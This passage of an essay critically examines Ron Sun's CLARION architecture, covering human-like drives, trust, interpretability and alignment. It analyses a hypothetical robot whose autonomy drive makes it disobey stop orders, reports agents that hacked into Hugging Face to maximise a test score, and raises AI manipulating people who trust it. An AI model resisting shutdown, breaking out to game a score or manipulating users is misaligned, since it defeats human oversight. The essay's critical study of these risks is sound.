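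Sun expects an LLM to benefit from this arrangement because each module can specialise, and because separating reasoning from action makes long tasks easier to learn. But his case study contains only a partial specification and worked examples, with no experiment to show a gain over the same LLM used alone. An experiment is needed because, in the knife example, an LLM without CLARION might also suggest looking in the kitchen. The extra modules would then make the agent more complex without improving its answer. They might help on a longer task, where the agent has to remember what it has tried.

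### Birds, aeroplanes and the bitter lesson

Even a successful copy of the mind would not prove Sun's stronger claim, because a design can work without being necessary. Birds were the best fliers for a long time, but aeroplanes fly with fixed wings and engines. The Wright brothers got an idea for keeping an aircraft balanced from the way birds twist their wings, but they did not copy the flapping or the feathers. AI engineers could likewise borrow an idea such as episodic memory from psychology without adopting CLARION's list of drives or matching human error rates as it does.

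Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, drew a harsher conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but general methods that can use growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually work better. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion in 1997, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

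Sutton was not writing about Sun, and CLARION is not a typical target because it learns much of its knowledge, partly by the same kind of reinforcement learning that Sutton helped to develop. Sun thinks a mind starts with some innate structure and learns the rest. But Sutton also warned against building in "how we think we think", and CLARION's four subsystems and two levels are that kind of structure. Sun can fairly answer that every learning system, including an LLM, needs some structure. They would still differ on how to choose it. Sun would start from psychological evidence, while Sutton's account of AI's history supports choosing whatever keeps improving as computing power grows.

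### AI in late 2026

Events since 2024 have mostly supported Sutton's view. By late 2026, agents built on LLMs could often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, and developers had built them without an architecture validated against human data. The agents also kept to the goals people had given them during long tasks, so an agent doesn't need drives of its own to pursue a goal. Sun's point about motives still applies to an agent that must decide for itself what is worth doing.

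Much of the progress comes from models that reason at length before answering, writing out intermediate steps, detecting errors and trying other approaches. Sun anticipated the objection that such models go beyond intuition. He replied that human intuition can also learn to handle logic and mathematics, as when a chess master sees a good move before analysing it. Good performance at reasoning therefore doesn't prove that a model has explicit processes.

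That is true, but the reply weakens his case that copying human cognition makes an agent more capable. If training can make intuition good enough for complex mathematics, an agent has less need of a separate symbolic level. The comparison with a chess master also fits poorly, because a reasoning model reaches many of its answers only after working through the steps. If those written steps count as explicit thought, then deliberation does help, as Sun always maintained, but a neural network can learn to do it without the symbolic machinery he thought necessary.

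Sun's case is stronger for open-ended work. In research, for example, an agent often has no way to test whether an answer is right, so it must judge which findings matter and when to try again. Agents remain less reliable at such work than at tasks with checkable answers. Judging one's own work is a form of self-monitoring, which Sun listed among the things LLMs lacked. It is less clear whether a human-like metacognitive subsystem would help, because people also overrate their own work and a faithful copy would do the same.

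### Does the credit belong to psychology?

Developers have given LLM agents some of the other things on Sun's list, including records of past events, planning and routines for checking their own work. Some drew directly on psychology. Sun cites OlaGPT, a 2023 system whose designers took modules for attention, memory and learning from existing cognitive architectures. He also cites the "generative agents" of Joon Sung Park and colleagues, which store their experiences in plain language, draw general conclusions from them and consult these when planning. Sun calls some of this work "not very 'cognitive'".

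An engineer could have reached many of the same solutions without psychology. An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task needs somewhere to keep notes and a way to find the relevant ones. Programmers were keeping time-stamped logs and testing their results long before LLMs. Psychology supplied names and ideas for memory and self-checking, but agents that use them don't have to forget at a human rate or make human mistakes. Their success is therefore evidence that memory and self-checking are useful, but it is little evidence for or against the psychological realism that sets CLARION apart.

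Sun has in turn borrowed from research on LLM agents. His 2025 design takes its method of ranking memories by importance, relevance and recency from Park and colleagues, and its reflection after a failed attempt from other work in the field. LLMs would supply its language and most of its knowledge of the world. In 2024 Sun wrote that LLMs could lift existing cognitive architectures "beyond laboratory toys", conceding that decades of psychological modelling had not produced agents fit for practical work.

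## Are human-like agents easier to understand and trust?

An agent that performs no better than its rivals might still be worth building if people understood it more easily and knew when to rely on it. Sun made this case most fully in a paper on human–machine symbiosis (a close partnership between people and machines), published online in 2017 and in print in 2020. He calls the paper an opinion article, and it reports no experiment in which people worked with a CLARION agent.

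### From similar motives to trust

When a colleague glances at the clock and leaves a meeting early, the others may guess that she has a train to catch. They can do this because they know roughly what people want and how they try to get it. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Sun argues that people could apply it more easily to a machine if its motives resembled their own. Once they understood its motives, they could predict what it would do and could come to trust it. The machine would also understand people better. For example, it could recognise that a teammate was frustrated and help find a solution.

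Some researchers define trust as confidence that an agent will help to achieve one's goals. Sun thinks real trust also involves empathy and depends on similar motives, so people's reliance on a self-driving car or a robotic vacuum cleaner falls short of it. He traces this kind of trust to prehistory, when people needed their groups to survive. Some critics reply that a machine can never earn full trust because it has never lost a parent or had a heart attack. Sun answers that the same is true of many young people. He thinks experiences can differ as long as motives are similar.

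Sun's definition of trust decides part of the answer in advance, because if real trust requires similar motives, a machine without them can't earn it, however good its record. But most users only need to know how far they can rely on a machine. Sun himself expects trust to grow when machines prove reliable and safe, which they can do without human-like motives.

Knowing an agent's motives is also of limited help in predicting what it will do, because CLARION chooses its goals partly at random. When the robot heard a crack overhead, even an observer who knew exactly how strongly it wanted to retreat and to explore could have predicted its choice only 52% of the time at a temperature of 1. A real observer would have to guess the motives too. An engineer could make the agent more predictable by lowering the temperature, but it would then stop reproducing some human behaviour, such as probability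 matching.

### Readable behaviour and open mechanisms

People can understand an agent by explaining its behaviour with ordinary psychology, as they do with their friends, or by inspecting the mechanism behind it. They can understand a machine in the first way even if it works quite differently from a person. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* points out that a system might reach human-like judgements through entirely non-human internal representations. Sun hopes that an agent with human-like processes would keep behaving as people expect in unfamiliar situations, where one that resembles people only superficially might not.

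CLARION's drives and goals help with both everyday and technical understanding of an agent. Anyone can follow the explanation that a robot entered a room because it was curious. Engineers can record the strength of each drive and calculate how much it contributed to the choice of goal, which nobody can do with a human. They can also inspect the explicit rules.

The neural level remains opaque. An engineer can read the value that a network gives to an action, but not the reasons for that value. If the agent acts on the network's choice, it may have no rule that explains the action. Sun's 2025 design would make inspection harder because it uses LLMs, which are far larger than CLARION's traditional networks.

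Some of this opacity follows from the theory, because an agent that faithfully copied people's implicit processes could not report the reasons for many of its intuitive choices.

### Rules for predicting personality

Bottom-up learning is a partial remedy because it turns some of what a network has learned into explicit rules. Killian and Sun (2025) tried this on personality prediction in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*. Despite the title, they used SBERT, a language model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They acknowledge that SBERT is not an LLM and present the work as a first step towards using one.

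Their data were 2,467 essays in which people wrote down their thoughts as they came. Each essay had a yes-or-no label for each of five personality traits, and Killian and Sun predicted one of these, openness to experience. SBERT turned each essay into 768 numbers, from which a small neural network predicted the label. They then extracted rules in these steps:

1. They took an essay that the network had classified correctly and hid a few consecutive words.
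2. They measured how much the network's error rose. A large rise meant that the hidden phrase had mattered to the prediction.
3. They repeated this for every phrase of the same length in every correctly classified essay, and kept the phrases with the largest effects as rules. Some rules pointed to high openness and others to low.
4. They applied a rule to any essay that contained a phrase with a similar meaning, as measured by SBERT.
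5. They deleted rules that were right less than 65% of the time. In one version, they also widened rules by letting one word vary.

The combined system gave the rules priority over the network only for the kinds of prediction on which the rules had done better in training. In the three examples that Killian and Sun report, these were predictions of low openness.

| Example | Correct, network alone | Correct, network with rules | Share of cases the rules covered |
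|---|---|---|---|
| First | 311 of 494 (63.0%) | 315 of 494 (63.8%) | 17% |
| Second | 294 of 494 (59.5%) | 298 of 494 (60.3%) | 22% |
| Third, with widened rules | 154 of 247 (62.3%) | 156 of 247 (63.2%) | 47% |

The gains are too small to show that the rules improve prediction. In the first example, the rules produced a net gain of four correct answers. Even if they changed only four answers, all from wrong to right, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 16. If they also made some answers worse, a net gain of four by chance would be more likely. Killian and Sun also chose examples in which the rules had helped, and they describe these examples as illustrations from preliminary experiments.

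They argue that the rules make the system easier to explain even where accuracy hardly changes. A reader learns more from a phrase than from a list of 768 numbers, but the phrase doesn't explain why people who use it should be more or less open to experience. When the network makes the prediction, a matching rule may not be the reason, since the network takes in the whole essay. The rules also come only from correct predictions, so they are a poor guide to why the network makes mistakes.

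### Human motives and human values

Sun also thinks human-like motives would help with alignment, the problem of making AI act according to human intentions and values. Developers commonly train LLMs on people's ratings of their answers. In 2024, Sun argued that AI needs to go beyond such methods and that motives are central to alignment. An agent with a drive for fairness would have its own reason to treat people fairly. His paper on symbiosis gives the example of honour, the drive to follow social norms and avoid blame. He argues that a robot with this drive would behave properly, provided it had learned the relevant norms.

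As evidence, Sun cites *Two Models of Moral Judgment* (Bretz and Sun, 2018), which compared two computer models of how people judge moral questions. One followed a theory in which emotion and reason conflict. Such theories try to explain why many people accept pressing a switch that kills one person to save several others, but object to dropping someone through a trapdoor for the same purpose. The second act may provoke a stronger emotional response. The other model based moral judgement on motives, and Bretz and Sun found that it accounted for human judgements more accurately.

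A more accurate model of moral judgement would not by itself make an agent behave better. The model succeeds if it reproduces people's answers, including inconsistent ones. An agent could predict those answers perfectly and then ignore them, just as a swindler may know what the victim considers fair. Sun's claim about alignment also requires that the motives in the model govern what the agent does, and that people want the agent to have those motives.

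Not all of CLARION's motives fit that description. Sun lists 17 largely innate primary drives and sorts them by whether they move an agent towards rewards, away from punishments, or both.

| Direction | Primary drives |
|---|---|
| Towards rewards | Food, water, reproduction, nurturance, curiosity, dominance and power, recognition and achievement |
| Away from punishments | Sleep, avoiding danger, avoiding unpleasant stimuli, honour, conservation (preserving and organising things) |
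| Both | Affiliation and belongingness, similance (identifying with others and imitating them), deference, autonomy, fairness |

Nurturance, the drive to care for others in need, would suit a robot that looks after patients. So would deference, the drive to willingly serve a person of higher status. But human psychology also includes dominance, the drive to have power over others, and autonomy, the drive to resist their control.

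Suppose an operator tells a robot to stop. To use invented numbers, deference gives the goal "stop" a strength of 0.6, and autonomy gives "carry on" a strength of 0.4. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot stops with probability 0.88, so it disobeys about one time in eight. The operator would easily understand why, because people dislike taking orders too, but that understanding wouldn't make the operator any safer.

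Sun asks what would guarantee that an independent machine's motives were compatible with people's. He replies that people have largely managed to cooperate over the long term despite their conflicts, so people and human-like machines could learn to cooperate too. He adds that such machines would at least be more predictable than "arbitrarily engineered systems". He sees this as a reason for hope, but leaves the question open until there is evidence to settle it.

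The comparison with human cooperation leaves out much of what makes people cooperate. By Sun's own account, social ties, norms and mutual dependence limit what people choose to do. A machine could have a drive to belong without needing anyone else for food, income or protection. If it could also copy itself, punishment would deter it less than it deters a person.

### Stereotypes and failing arithmetic

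A realistic copy of the mind would have human faults as well as human motives. In a 2003 experiment by Lambert and colleagues, people saw a black or a white face and then had to say whether an object was a tool or a gun. In socially stressful situations, they were much more likely to mistake a tool for a gun after seeing a black face. Sun reports that CLARION reproduces this result. In the model, stress strengthens drives to avoid punishment, and the metacognitive subsystem then shifts control towards the implicit level. The networks at that level have learned stereotypes from experience, and explicit rules now have less chance to correct them.

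The same mechanism explains why people get worse at arithmetic under pressure. Beilock and colleagues showed this decline in 2004 with problems about remainders, such as whether 51 and 19 leave the same remainder when divided by 4 (both leave 3). Most people have to work through these problems deliberately, so an agent that switches to intuition will make more mistakes.

A psychologist would count it as a success when one mechanism explains two such different findings. In a security robot, the same mechanism would be a dangerous fault, because the robot's judgement would get worse just when a mistake could kill someone. An engineer could cut the link between stress and implicit processing, but this would make the agent somewhat less realistic. Sun's paper on symbiosis doesn't discuss which human weaknesses a practical agent should keep.

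Similar motives don't make people honest with one another. Two business partners may both want money and recognition, and one may cheat the other to get them. Understanding the other person's motives makes the deception easier. Sun suggests that human-like machines could monitor people's emotions and motivation and help regulate them during difficult tasks. A machine with that ability could also manipulate people, especially if they trusted it because it seemed like them.

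### Two objections to human-like AI

Some researchers doubt that AI should resemble people. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, reject human intelligence as the standard for AI, though they were not replying to Sun. They define intelligence as the capacity to realise complex goals, which many kinds of system could have. They point out that human intelligence has a small working memory, loses knowledge over time and is subject to more than 200 known biases. Evolution had many millions of years to refine perception and movement, but probably less than 100,000 to develop abstract thought. Korteling and colleagues would rather build machines that make up for these limits than reproduce them.

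Korteling and colleagues agree with Sun that people need a good mental model of the machines they work with. But while Sun would build a machine to fit the model people already have of one another, Korteling and colleagues would teach people a new model to fit the machine, including how its abilities differ from human abilities.

They come close to Sun in conceding that true collaboration, with common goals and mutual understanding, requires some form of human-like general intelligence. In 2021 they considered such intelligence distant and unnecessary for most uses. LLMs are now far more general than the specialised systems they had in mind, but their advice about training people has become more relevant. An LLM can converse like a person and still fail in ways a person would not, so a user who relies on ordinary psychology may trust it at the wrong moments.

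In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, warned that many people would come to believe that AIs were conscious and would campaign for their rights. He thought that simulated intrinsic motivation would add to the illusion of consciousness by making an AI look like a true agent. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Suleyman urged developers to avoid AI that claims to have feelings or that triggers human empathy by saying it wishes to live autonomously.

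Suleyman wasn't writing about Sun, but their aims conflict. Sun wants designers to build trust by "understanding and exploiting" people's natural tendency to trust those with similar motives, and he expects emotional responses to deepen that trust. Sun explicitly leaves subjective experience out of his account, so he needn't claim that a CLARION agent feels anything, but this doesn't answer Suleyman, who is concerned with how the machine appears to people.

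Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, went further and argued that AIs have no underlying motivations and must stay that way. He criticised Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on a document that treats their moral status as uncertain. He believed it might be impossible to control a powerful machine that thinks it has rights. He cited an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, told only to maximise their score on a test, worked together to hack into the AI company Hugging Face. He asked readers to imagine the same agents believing that people had imprisoned them unfairly.

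The incident supports Suleyman only in part. The agents broke out without anyone giving them a human-like drive for autonomy or power, so leaving such drives out is not enough to make AI safe. The incident is also an example of the unforeseeable behaviour Sun fears from arbitrarily engineered systems. But a drive to resist control could have given the agents another reason to break out.

### Choosing which drives to include

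Sun could reply to many of these objections that engineers don't have to copy every human motive at full strength. CLARION already represents personality differences largely through the strength of its drives, so a designer could make an agent high in nurturance and fairness and leave out dominance and autonomy. Sun doesn't make this reply in the paper on symbiosis, but he does say there that outside instructions could give an agent new drives based on the primary ones.

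Removing a drive would not be enough where safety is at stake. If the robot ordered to stop had no drive for autonomy, "carry on" would have a strength of 0 and the robot would obey with probability 0.998. It would still disobey about once in 400 orders, because of the random draw. An explicit rule that blocked the forbidden action would be safer, and some versions of CLARION allow such rules. Sun could also give this answer, but he doesn't in the paper.

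Sun could meet part of Suleyman's objection with an agent that uses its drives to choose goals but presents itself plainly as a machine and doesn't talk about feelings. This would satisfy much of what Suleyman asked for in 2025, but not his later demand that AI have no motivations. It would also give people fewer clues to the agent's goals, and providing those clues was the reason for making it human-like.

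Choosing which drives to include creates a similar problem. A robot without the drive to avoid danger might walk into a burning building, which would surprise bystanders who expected it to act like a person. Its designers would have to explain to people how it differs from humans, which is the kind of training that Korteling and colleagues recommend.
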